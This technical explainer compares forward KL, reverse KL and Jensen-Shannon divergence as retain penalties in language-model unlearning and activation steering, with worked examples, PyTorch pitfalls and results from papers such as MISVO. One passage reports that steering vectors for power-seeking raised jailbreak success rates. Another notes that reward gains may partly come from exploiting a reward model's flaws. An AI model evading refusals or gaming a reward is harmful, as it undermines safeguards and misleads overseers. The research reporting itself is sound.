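# Forward KL, reverse KL and other divergences as retain penalties in unlearning and steering

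## What a retain penalty is and how the divergences are defined

A retain penalty is the part of a training objective that keeps a language model's behaviour unchanged outside the intended target of a deliberate change. Such changes tend to spread because the weights that store one fact also help to store others, and a nudge to the model's internal state can affect its answers on every subject. Developers therefore usually have to protect the rest of the model's behaviour explicitly. A retain penalty compares the changed model's predictions with a reference, usually the original model's predictions, and adds the discrepancy to the loss. The usual measure of discrepancy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, whose value depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared.

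### Two kinds of intervention

Unlearning is an intervention that makes a model forget specific content by updating its existing weights, because retraining from scratch without that content costs too much. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. A model trained on web text may answer questions about this person, who may want the information removed. Developers need a forget set, which holds the content to remove, and a retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. To have full control over both sets, Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors, trained models on 20 questions and answers about each, and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while retaining the others.

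The damage can be severe. Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after two passes over the forget set, even on questions about real authors and general world facts. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, trained a small model away from harmful answers for about 1,000 batches without protecting its other abilities. When asked an ordinary question about the languages of Europe, the model only repeated a formatting header.

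Steering, the other kind of intervention, leaves the weights unchanged. To make a customer-service assistant write more formally, for example, an engineer runs the model on pairs of formal and casual texts and records the hidden activations (the numbers that the network computes between input and output). Subtracting the average casual activations from the average formal ones gives a steering vector, v. At each token, the engineer then replaces the activations h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the steering.

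Steering has side effects too. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) built steering vectors for three behaviours, including self-awareness and power-seeking. The vectors were not meant to weaken refusals, but jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, succeeded more often on the steered models. Their average success rate rose from 24.5% to 35.0% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 1.5% to 12.5% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

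### The common objective

Both kinds of intervention fit one formula:

total loss = target loss + λ × retain penalty

The target loss produces the wanted change, and λ is a positive number that sets how strongly unwanted change is penalized. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the same objective but gives each term its own weight. This doesn't change which model is best, because that depends only on the ratio of the two weights.

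In unlearning, the simplest target loss is the ordinary training loss on the forget set with its sign reversed. Training on this loss, called gradient ascent, makes the answers in the forget set less likely. In steering, the target is often a reward. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maximises the expected reward minus λ times a KL divergence. Flipping the signs gives the formula above.

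Methods differ widely in what they train. An unlearning run on a model such as Llama-2-7B can update billions of weights. Entesari and colleagues freeze all the weights and optimize only the steering vectors, one for each position in the response, which they add just before the model's last layer. *CANS* (2026), a steering method, adjusts scaling coefficients on neurons and measures lost capability by KL drift from the unmodified model. Li and Kasneci start from a finished steering vector and learn a single direction to remove from it.

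### From logits to divergences

A language model works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For every token v in its vocabulary it computes a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of v = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), with the sum over all tokens w

Suppose a model has a toy vocabulary of three tokens and, after the text "For breakfast she had a cup of", gives logits of 2.64 for "coffee", 1.61 for "tea" and 0 for "milk". Softmax exponentiates these to about 14, 5 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 20, to get probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Adding the same constant to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

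This is the original model's next-token distribution, p. If an intervention aimed at something unrelated changes the distribution for the same text to q = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), "tea" loses most of its probability to "coffee". The table gives the size of this side effect under each measure, using natural logarithms. In the row for Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), m is the midpoint of p and q, (0.80, 0.15, 0.05).

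| Measure | Formula at one position | What it compares | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)] | The two models' log-probabilities, averaged with the original model's probabilities as weights | 0.226 |
| Reverse KL | KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) ln [q(v) / p(v)] | The two models' log-probabilities, averaged with the intervened model's probabilities as weights | 0.146 |
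| JSD | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) | Each model with the midpoint between them | 0.043 |
| Retain cross-entropy | −ln q(y) | The intervened model with the token y that comes next in the retain text | 0.105 if y is "coffee", 2.996 if y is "tea" |

Both KL divergences are zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and neither has an upper limit. JSD is symmetric in p and q and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. Researchers often call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, based on which errors each one penalizes most.

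Retain cross-entropy is the only one of the four measures that does not use p. It is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which equals the forward KL when p is replaced by a distribution that puts all its probability on the token in the text. If the retain text continues with "coffee", the intervention lowers this loss from 0.357 under the original model to 0.105, whereas the other three measures penalise the same shift.

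Gradient difference is a whole objective built from cross-entropy. In the version that Maini and colleagues use, it is

−L(forget set) + L(retain set)

where L is the average cross-entropy on the answer tokens. Training raises the loss on one set and lowers it on the other. Maini and colleagues also test a variant that keeps the forget term and replaces the retain term with KL(p‖q), averaged over the positions in each retain example and then over the examples.

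A divergence can also appear in the target loss, where it serves a different purpose. Singh and colleagues use JSD in both losses. On the retain set it keeps the model close to its original predictions, and on the forget set it pulls the model towards the reply "No idea". A result about the forget term may therefore not hold for the retain term.

### Why the names mislead

"Forward KL" usually means that the fixed reference comes first and the trained model second. Yao and colleagues follow this convention with their retain term, KL(original‖unlearned), which they contrast with the reverse KL used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Entesari and colleagues put the steered model first, so their penalty is a reverse KL.

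Masked Diffusion Unlearning (MDU) breaks the convention. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, designed it for models that fill in masked words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. For each question in the forget set, MDU pulls the model's answer towards an "anchor", the original model's prediction with the question hidden. The paper's abstract calls this loss a forward KL, but its formula puts the trained model first, in the position of q in KL(q‖p). Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, point out that this is the opposite of the usual meaning in variational inference and knowledge distillation. They replace "forward" and "reverse" with "anchor-first" and "anchor-last", which are harder to misread. The KL is MDU's forget term. Its retain term is a reconstruction loss, the counterpart of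 retain cross-entropy for this type of model.

Papers differ in what they mean by p and q, as well as in how they name the divergences. In *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026), p is the trained model and q is the reference, so that paper's reverse KL is KL(p‖q). The sign can also differ. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) defines its regulariser as minus the KL from the original model to the unlearned one, which is a quantity to maximise.

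Papers can also reverse or omit the direction of the KL divergence when describing another paper's method. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, list the retain term of Yao and colleagues with the trained model first, but the original formula has it second. Anyone who implemented the method from the later description would get the other divergence. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, describe the same term only as the KL divergence "between the unlearning model and normal model", without giving the direction.

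A penalty's formula is a more reliable guide to its direction than its name. The distribution that comes first inside the brackets multiplies the logarithm and so supplies the weights. The penalty is a forward KL if that distribution belongs to the frozen original model, and a reverse KL if it belongs to the model under training. The direction can differ between losses in the same paper. Li and Kasneci put the unsteered model first in their safety loss, which covers only tokens typical of refusals, but put the model with the corrected vector first in the loss that preserves the steering effect.

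### Reading the direction off code

Code adds a trap of its own. PyTorch, the software library in which researchers write much of this work, has a function `kl_div(input, target)`. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, the first argument is the model's output and the second is the distribution to match, and the function computes target × (log target − input). The target supplies the weights. The arguments therefore run in the reverse of the mathematical order, as the documentation itself warns. To make matters worse, PyTorch also has a function called `kl_divergence(p, q)`, which does follow the mathematical order. With `F` as the usual abbreviation for PyTorch's functional module, `log_p` and `log_q` as log-probabilities, and `P` and `Q` as distribution objects:

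```
F.kl_div(log_q, log_p, log_target=True, reduction="batchmean")  # forward, KL(p‖q)
F.kl_div(log_p, log_q, log_target=True, reduction="batchmean")  # reverse, KL(q‖p)
torch.distributions.kl_divergence(P, Q)                         # forward, KL(p‖q)
```

The breakfast example can be used to check which divergence the code computes. When the two distributions are passed as a batch of one, forward KL gives 0.226 and reverse KL gives 0.146. A negative result suggests that the first argument was passed as plain probabilities instead of the log-probabilities the function expects. KL divergence is never negative, but passing plain probabilities for q, with p as the target, gives −1.39.

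The reduction setting in PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.kl_div* also changes the effective λ. By default, the function divides by the total number of elements, which counts every vocabulary token at every position. According to its documentation, the result is not the true KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a λ of 1 then has the effect of a λ of 1/32,000 on the average KL per position. The recommended setting, "batchmean", divides only by the size of the first dimension. If the data still have separate dimensions for sequences and positions, this leaves a sum over positions, so long retain texts count for more than short ones.

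Argument order does not affect ordinary JSD, but some libraries offer a generalised version with a parameter β that can weight the two distributions unequally. Order matters in that version unless β = ½. Code on Hugging Face takes the trained model's output first, again unlike the mathematical notation.

### The three choices in a penalty

A retain penalty requires choosing a divergence, the text on which to compute it, and the weight λ. The text may come from a fixed dataset or from one of the models, and the penalty measures changes only on that text.

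Researchers set λ in different ways. Maini and colleagues give the forget and retain terms equal weight. Doshi and Stickland fix the retain weight at 1 and tune the forget weight, which took roughly ten runs for each combination of dataset, method and model. Li and Kasneci set a limit on each side effect instead of choosing a weight by hand. During training, each weight rises when its side effect exceeds the limit and falls when the side effect is below it.

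The strength of a retain penalty depends on both λ and the divergence it multiplies. In the breakfast example, the penalty for the same side effect is about five times as large under forward KL as under JSD. An experiment that swaps one for the other at a fixed λ therefore also changes the penalty's strength, and that change alone, rather than the shape of the divergence, may explain a difference in the results.

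## Which kinds of damage each divergence charges for most

Changing λ scales the penalty on every side effect by the same factor, so it can't change which of two side effects a given divergence penalizes more. Switching between forward and reverse KL can reverse that order.

### Dropping a likely word and promoting an unlikely one

Suppose the original model continues the text "On Sunday they went for a" with "walk", "swim" or "sofa", and gives them probabilities p = (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). An intervention aimed at something unrelated could damage this prediction in two ways:

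- It could drop a good alternative. With q = (0.94, 0.01, 0.05), "swim" almost disappears and "walk" takes its probability.
- It could promote an unlikely word. With q = (0.30, 0.27, 0.43), "sofa" becomes the most likely continuation, while "walk" and "swim" each lose 40% of their probability.

The table splits each divergence into the contributions of the three words. Because of rounding, some rows don't add up exactly.

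| Divergence | Damage | "walk" | "swim" | "sofa" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | drops "swim" | −0.32 | 1.71 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Forward KL | promotes "sofa" | 0.26 | 0.23 | −0.11 | 0.38 |
| Reverse KL | drops "swim" | 0.59 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Reverse KL | promotes "sofa" | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| JSD | drops "swim" | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.17 |
| JSD | promotes "sofa" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

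Forward KL penalizes losing "swim" 3.7 times as much as promoting "sofa". Reverse KL penalizes promoting "sofa" slightly more. JSD also penalizes losing "swim" more, but by a smaller margin than forward KL. Retain cross-entropy gives the same order as forward KL if the retain text follows the original model's probabilities.

The difference comes from the weights. Forward KL weights "swim" by its original probability of 0.45, so the word contributes 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.01) = 1.71. Reverse KL weights it by only 0.01, so it contributes almost nothing, and nearly all of the 0.56 comes from "walk", which has become too likely.

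Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever one word loses goes to others, and reverse KL depends mainly on which words gain it. If the probability that "swim" loses went to "sofa" instead of "walk", giving q = (0.50, 0.01, 0.49), reverse KL would nearly double, from 0.56 to 1.08, while forward KL would rise only from 1.40 to 1.60.

More extreme damage widens the gap between the two divergences. If "swim" fell to 0.001 and "walk" took the rest, forward KL would reach 2.43, and it would grow without limit as "swim" approached zero. Reverse KL would be 0.60 and could never pass 0.61.

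Reverse KL has no upper limit for promoted words. A starting probability of 5% is high for "sofa", since a real model has tens of thousands of tokens and gives the nonsensical ones tiny probabilities. Suppose "sofa" started at 0.0001, with "walk" and "swim" sharing the rest in the same proportions as before, and the intervention still raised it to 0.43. Reverse KL would rise from 0.63 to 3.28, but forward KL would be only 0.56, which is also its ceiling for a word raised to 0.43, however absurd the word is. Forward KL therefore does little to distinguish an unusual word from an absurd one.

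### What "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" predict

The modes of a distribution are its peaks, here "walk" and "swim". Forward KL is high when a model misses either peak, so training on it favours covering both, even if some probability goes to poor words. Forward KL is therefore called "mode-covering", or in some papers "mass-covering" or "mean-seeking". Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because it rises only a limited amount when a model covers "walk" alone, as long as the model avoids "sofa".

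In a retain penalty, these labels predict different side effects. If reverse KL penalizes dropping words only lightly, as its label implies, the intervened model may lose diversity by giving the same answer every time or no longer giving a correct but less common one. If forward KL penalizes promoting unlikely words only lightly, as its label implies, odd tokens can get through, and a single one can make the rest of the text incoherent because the model bases each token on the previous ones.

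*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for mathematics, describes penalties towards a reference model similarly. In *ToDi*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues also conclude from the gradients that forward KL raises the probability of tokens the trained model underestimates, while reverse KL lowers the probability of those it overestimates.

Forward KL protects rare answers less than the term "mode-covering" can suggest. If an answer falls from 1% to 0.01% and the other answers gain the lost probability in proportion to their original probabilities, forward KL is 0.036 and reverse KL is 0.009. Forward KL is about four times as large, but both values are tiny compared with those in the table, and a target loss could easily outweigh either one.

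### Both directions have the same minimum

Each KL divergence, as a function of q, has a single minimum at q = p. A model that could set its probabilities freely at every position would therefore end at p under either direction and keep every mode. Garber and Tirer make this point to explain why the labels can't account for their own results, in which the direction of the KL in the forget term strongly affected forgetting.

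The labels can matter only if something prevents q from matching p. In the standard textbook example, the model's form is too limited, because a single bell curve cannot match a distribution with several peaks. Minimising forward KL gives a wide curve that covers the peaks and the valleys between them, whereas minimising reverse KL gives a narrow curve on one peak.

With a retain penalty, the intervened model can usually reproduce p, because it starts as a copy of the original model or as the original model plus a vector that could be zero. The target loss then moves it away from p. Evidence about models that are too small to match p therefore applies only indirectly to retain penalties.

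### How well the labels transfer to language models

Most of that evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger teacher. Here p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. Distillation traditionally uses forward KL, but several papers had switched to reverse KL on the grounds that it stops the student from wasting probability on the teacher's many unlikely tokens.

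Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argued that this reasoning assumes the student's distribution has a single peak, like a bell curve, and that both distributions are continuous. Neither is true of a language model, whose vocabulary is finite and whose softmax function allows any number of peaks. They proved that, for both forward and reverse KL, the gradient with respect to the student's logits is zero only when q = p. In toy experiments, students trained with either divergence from the same starting point matched the teacher after 200 epochs (passes through the data), whatever the shape of the teacher's distribution.

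Early in training, however, Wu and colleagues found that forward KL first fitted the "head" of the distribution, meaning the tokens to which the teacher gives high probability, while reverse KL first fitted the "tail" of unlikely ones. This matches the three-word example, where "swim" belongs to the head and "sofa" to the tail. The early difference matters because real training runs are much shorter than 200 epochs. Wu and colleagues also designed a loss that gives forward KL more weight when the head fits worse than the tail, and reverse KL more weight when the tail fits worse. Swapping those weights lowered the scores on all three of their test sets, which supports the head-and-tail explanation.

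With real models, the gap between forward and reverse KL was small. Wu and colleagues distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into a 120-million-parameter one for 20 epochs, and the 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA into the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA for 10 epochs. They scored the smaller models' answers with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. Reverse KL did better in five of the six comparisons, but never by more than about 1.7 points.

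They also asked GPT-4 to rate TinyLLaMA's answers on a ten-point scale. Diversity averaged 5.23 after training with forward KL and 5.30 with reverse KL. Going by the labels, forward KL should have scored higher, but a gap of 0.07 is too small to be much evidence either way. The quality scores differed more, at 4.98 for forward KL and 5.63 for reverse KL. This gives the labels some support, since it is roughly what one would expect if reverse KL kept the student away from tokens to which the teacher assigned low probability.

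### Objections to the equivalence

The proof by Wu and colleagues assumes that training can set the logits at each position independently. In a real model, the same weights produce the logits at every position, so improving one prediction can make another worse. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the equivalence requires a student with enough capacity and training that reaches the exact optimum, and that these conditions rarely hold. It also argues that reverse KL can stay low while the student matches the teacher poorly on tokens other than the target.

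*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position, describing the head-and-tail analysis as qualifying the usual labels. In the matched mathematics comparisons it cites, reverse KL beat forward KL by 2.45 points on average, but in one setting it also came with low entropy and much longer responses.

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, so it is one way to test the labels. In the three-word example, the original entropy is 0.86. Dropping "swim" lowers it to 0.25, and promoting "sofa" raises it to 1.08.

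Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, used entropy to work out when the direction matters. Their toy student has one weight matrix that must produce a separate next-token distribution for each of many contexts, and adding contexts makes the task harder. With few contexts, the student ended with almost the same entropy as the teacher under every divergence, in line with Wu and colleagues. With too many contexts to fit, the divergences came apart. Zucchet and Linderman proved that at any local optimum of forward KL, on average over the contexts:

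entropy of q = entropy of p + KL(p‖q)

The proof multiplies all the student's logits by a common factor. At an optimum, a small change in this factor has no first-order effect on the loss, so the average logit must be the same under p and q. The cross-entropy −Σ p ln q and the student's entropy −Σ q ln q differ only in that average, so they must be equal. The cross-entropy is also the entropy of p plus KL(p‖q), which gives the formula. Under forward KL, a student that can't match its teacher therefore ends up too spread out, with entropy that exceeds the teacher's by the remaining divergence.

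Reverse KL has no such guarantee. It usually lowered the toy student's entropy, but raised it when there were far too many contexts or when the teacher's predictions were very diffuse. So even a limited model is not always mode-seeking under reverse KL.

Zucchet and Linderman then distilled three larger Qwen3 models into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. With every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. They ran each combination only once, but the pattern was the same whether the student or the teacher generated the training text. This is good evidence that the labels describe real tendencies in language models that can't match their reference.

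The formula doesn't apply directly to a retain penalty, because it describes a model trained on forward KL alone. Adding a target loss moves the optimum, so the entropy of q may be higher or lower than the formula gives.

### When a target loss pulls against the penalty

Reinforcement learning is a closer parallel to a retain penalty. A reward for good answers acts as the target loss, and the objective often includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The best compromise between the two terms depends on the reward and λ as well as on the direction of the KL.

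The labels can fail here too, since a mode-covering penalty doesn't guarantee a diverse model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) showed that in common settings, such as a weak penalty combined with equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimum tends to concentrate its probability under both forward and reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected objective that preserved diversity with either direction, while using either one without the correction did not.

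Experiments that favour one direction disagree about which is better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compared the two on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that mass-covering divergences improved both the share of problems solved on the first attempt and the share solved at least once in several attempts. Both results are compatible with forward KL preserving more variety, since whether variety helps depends on the task. The aim of a retain penalty is to keep the original amount of variety, even where less would raise a benchmark score.

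Claims about forgetting need the same care, because the KL may not compare the trained model with the original one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts fine-tuning on example answers, which minimises a forward KL, with reinforcement learning, which minimises a reverse KL. In the book's illustration, forward KL causes more forgetting even though it is mode-covering, because it pulls probability away from an old mode to cover the new target. Reverse KL moves a newer mode to the target and leaves the old one unchanged. Both divergences compare the model with the training target, whereas a retain penalty compares it with the original model, so this result doesn't show that reverse KL is the better retain penalty.

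### Why unlearning papers choose forward KL

Papers on unlearning rarely explain their choice of KL direction. *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) is an exception. It introduces a method that concentrates the forget loss on the tokens carrying the unwanted knowledge. For the retain penalty, Wu and Zhou use forward KL because it penalises the updated model for giving low probability to tokens the original model was confident about. They add that forward KL directly bounds the drift in the model's outputs on retain data, and call it the standard choice in gradient-based unlearning.

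The first reason is sound for the loss of "swim", where forward KL is by far the larger of the two divergences, but it doesn't cover the promotion of "sofa". The point about drift doesn't favour either direction, because by Pinsker's inequality the total probability that moves between tokens is at most √(KL/2) for both forward and reverse KL.

Papers disagree about which direction of KL is standard, which weakens the appeal to standard practice. Wu and Zhou cite Maini and colleagues, whose formula is a forward KL, and *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) lists a forward KL among its baselines. *CALIBURN* (2026) also cites Maini and colleagues for "a widely used formulation", but its formula puts the trained model first, which makes it a reverse KL.

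Wu and Zhou did not test reverse KL, so their experiments can't show whether it would have preserved more or less than forward KL. They ran their method on three models and two benchmarks, varying the share of tokens selected for forgetting and the weight of an entropy signal in that selection, but they kept the retain penalty as a forward KL with λ = 0.1. A different penalty could have made a difference, because on Llama-2-7B a score for how much of the retain answers the model could still reproduce fell from 0.84 before unlearning to between 0.43 and 0.68 under the four variants that updated only the selected tokens.

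## Why the choice of divergence hardly matters for small interventions

Forward and reverse KL differed so much on "swim" because its probability fell from 45% to 1%. When an intervention changes the predictions only slightly, the two directions give almost the same penalty, and JSD gives about a quarter of it.

### Both directions equal half a variance

Suppose an intervention adds δ(v) to the logit of each token v. The new log-probabilities are

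ln q(v) = ln p(v) + δ(v) − c, with c = ln Σ p(w) exp(δ(w))

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this into the definitions of the two divergences gives

KL(p‖q) = c − (average of δ under p)

KL(q‖p) = (average of δ under q) − c

For small δ, c is approximately the average of δ under p plus half its variance under p. The average under q is approximately the average under p plus the whole variance. Both divergences therefore come to

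½ Var(δ) = ½ [Σ p(v) δ(v)² − (Σ p(v) δ(v))²]

The first-order term is zero because both divergences have their minimum at q = p. If every logit changes by the same amount, the variance of the changes is zero, as it should be, because the softmax output stays the same.

In the walk, swim and sofa example, changing p = (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) to q = (0.51, 0.44, 0.05) gives nearly equal values: half the variance is 0.0002116, forward KL is 0.0002115 and reverse KL is 0.0002113. The table shows what happens as more probability moves from "swim" to "walk".

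| Probability moved | Half the variance | Forward KL | Reverse KL | 4 × JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000212 | 0.000211 | 0.000211 | 0.000211 |
| 0.05 | 0.00538 | 0.00535 | 0.00531 | 0.00532 |
| 0.15 | 0.0529 | 0.0513 | 0.0489 | 0.0498 |
| 0.44 | 2.38 | 1.40 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Forward and reverse KL first differ in the third-order term, which is μ₃/6 for forward KL and μ₃/3 for reverse KL, where μ₃ is the average cubed deviation of δ from its mean under p. Doubling a small δ makes each divergence about four times as large and the gap between them about eight times as large, so the gap doubles as a share of the penalty. In the table, μ₃ is negative, so forward KL is larger. When an unlikely word such as "sofa" gains probability, μ₃ is positive and reverse KL is larger.

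An exact formula shows where the gap comes from. Imagine moving the logits gradually from their original values to their final ones, and let V(t) be the variance of δ under the model's distribution after a fraction t of the journey. Then

KL(p‖q) = ∫ (1 − t) V(t) dt and KL(q‖p) = ∫ t V(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) uses the first formula, and Entesari and colleagues derive the second. Forward KL gives more weight to the variance near the original model, and reverse KL gives more to the variance near the intervened one. If V(t) barely changes between the two models, both integrals are about half of V(0).

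### JSD needs about four times the weight

JSD averages the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint, which is half as far from each as they are from each other. When p and q are close, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance, so each of these divergences is about a quarter of KL(p‖q), and so is JSD.

Both KL directions and JSD are f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio p(v)/q(v). Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, shows that when p and q are close, every f-divergence approximately equals the KL multiplied by f″(1), the curvature of f where the ratio is 1. This curvature is 1 for both KL directions and ¼ for JSD. Shannon adds that the divergences may behave very differently when p and q are far apart.

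Retain cross-entropy is an exception. Its minimum is generally not at q = p, so it can push the model away from its original predictions from the first step.

Replacing KL with JSD at the same λ weakens the penalty on small side effects about fourfold. Multiplying λ by 4 would restore the original strength for small changes, but no single factor works for large ones. When "swim" falls to 1%, forward KL is 8.2 times JSD and reverse KL is 3.3 times JSD. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning λ separately for each divergence, for example until all the models forget equally well, and then comparing the side effects.

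The same problem of scale arises in forget terms. In *f-FUM*, Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues (2026) removed training examples from image classifiers that several parties had trained together. They kept KL in the retain term and tried KL, JSD and the chi-squared divergence in the forget term. The choice changed the trade-off between forgetting and accuracy, improving it in some settings and giving mixed results in others. Chi-squared has a curvature of 2, eight times that of JSD, so part of the difference may come from scale. But a forget term is meant to drive the two distributions apart, so the small-change rule applies only at the start of the run.

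### A penalty on the effect of a steering vector

Entesari and colleagues use the second-order formula as the penalty itself. Their method, Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO), adds its vectors just before the last layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix W. The vector uₜ at position t therefore changes the logits by Wuₜ. Half the variance of this change is

½ uₜᵀ F uₜ, with F = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W

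where F is the Fisher information matrix for the steering vector.

Half the squared length of the vector would be a simpler penalty, but vectors of the same length can have very different effects. Suppose the last layer had only three inputs, each feeding the logit of one word. The Fisher penalty is 0.011 for adding 0.3 to the "walk" input, but only 0.002 for adding 0.3 to the "sofa" input, because "sofa" has little probability. Adding 0.173 to all three inputs gives a Fisher penalty of zero, since the predictions stay the same. All three vectors have length 0.3, so the length penalty is 0.045 for each.

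The quantity that Entesari and colleagues ultimately want to limit is the reverse KL between whole responses. It equals the sum of the reverse KLs at each position, averaged over texts that the steered model writes. Its gradient with respect to uₜ has two parts:

- The direct part is the effect of uₜ on the prediction at position t. For a given preceding text it is exactly Fuₜ, if F uses the steered model's probabilities.
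- The suffix term is the effect on later positions. The vector changes which token the model writes at position t, and so changes the text on which all later predictions depend. The later penalties may rise or fall as a result.

Estimating the suffix term requires sampling whole responses and can be very noisy, so MISVO leaves it out. It also computes F from the original model's probabilities, averages it over that model's responses, and keeps it fixed. The penalty's gradient is then a matrix-vector product, which doesn't require backpropagating through the rest of the network.

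Entesari and colleagues proved a limit on the total error in the gradient from these shortcuts:

error ≤ 3B³‖uₜ‖² + √V B³‖uₜ‖ Σ‖uₛ‖ + B³ Σ‖uᵣ‖²

Here B is the most W can stretch a vector, V is the vocabulary size, s runs over the earlier positions and r over the later ones. The first term limits the error from using the original model's probabilities, the second the error from using its text, and the third the error from omitting the suffix term. Halving every vector halves the penalty's gradient but cuts this limit to a quarter, so the error from these shortcuts becomes negligible relative to the gradient as the vectors shrink.

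MISVO starts from reverse KL, but its penalty fits forward KL at least as well. The forward KL between whole responses averages over the original model's text, as the fixed F does, and has no suffix term. The second-order approximation of this forward KL is exactly the MISVO penalty.

### Rewards, diversity and measured KL

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. A separate reward model scored responses to 500 open-ended prompts. For 120 programming problems, given only to the three smaller models, the reward was the share of unit tests passed. For each prompt, MISVO ran 16 rounds, each time generating 16 responses and adjusting its vectors towards those with higher rewards. For the two larger models, it ran 32 rounds of 32 responses. The score was the highest reward among all the responses.

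The baselines had the same number of attempts as MISVO. Best-of-N samples from the unsteered model and keeps the best response, while AISP steers at the same place in the network as MISVO but updates its vectors differently. MISVO had the highest average reward in five of the seven comparisons. In the other two, both on Llama-3-8B, it tied with best-of-N on programming problems, at 73.3% of tests passed, and scored lower than AISP on open-ended prompts, 10.80 to 11.07. On the open-ended prompts, the reward model that guided the search also graded the results, so part of the gain may come from exploiting its flaws.

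Diversity and coherence stayed close to best-of-N. On the open-ended prompts, diversity was slightly higher on all four models, for example 0.719 against 0.688 on the 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2.5. On the programming problems, it was equal or slightly lower. These scores are weak evidence about whether reverse KL is mode-seeking, because "diversity" here means few repeated phrases within one response, so a model that gave the same answer every time could still score well. "Coherence" measures how similar the response is in meaning to the prompt, not whether it is correct.

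Entesari and colleagues tested side effects more directly. They had the original LFM2.5 model write responses to 100 prompts, then added up the reverse KL at every position.

| Method | Best reward | Length of all vectors combined | Summed reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
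| Length penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | no vectors | no steering |

MISVO's vectors were 72% as long as those trained without a penalty. If they had pointed in the same directions, the second-order formula would predict about half the KL of the unpenalized vectors, or 83. The measured KL was 47.5, which suggests that the Fisher penalty also turned the vectors towards less disruptive directions.

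The comparison with the length penalty is less informative. That penalty produced vectors so short that they barely changed the predictions, so its low reward may only mean that it was too strong. The direct KL penalty's result is harder to explain, since it ended with a lower reward and a higher KL than its approximation. Noise in the sampled suffix term is a plausible explanation, but Entesari and colleagues did not establish the cause.

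Versions of the Fisher penalty with fewer shortcuts were also tested, in single runs with LFM2.5 on the 500 open-ended prompts. The standard version reached a reward of 9.26. Averaging F over the steered model's text gave 9.06, and also using the steered model's probabilities gave 8.92. Diversity and coherence differed by at most 0.013. The rewards are fairly close, but the gap of 0.34 between the highest and lowest is larger than MISVO's lead of 0.20 over AISP on the same model and prompts. With small enough vectors, the three versions would have been almost identical.

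MISVO took about 49 seconds per prompt on this model, against 24 for best-of-N, and needed about three times as much memory.

### Fisher penalties in middle layers and weights

Most steering methods add their vector in the middle of the network. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes the Fisher matrix for such a layer by multiplying the last layer's Fisher matrix on both sides by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the last layer's input with respect to the middle layer's activations. It then solves for the vector that achieves a given change with the smallest Fisher penalty.

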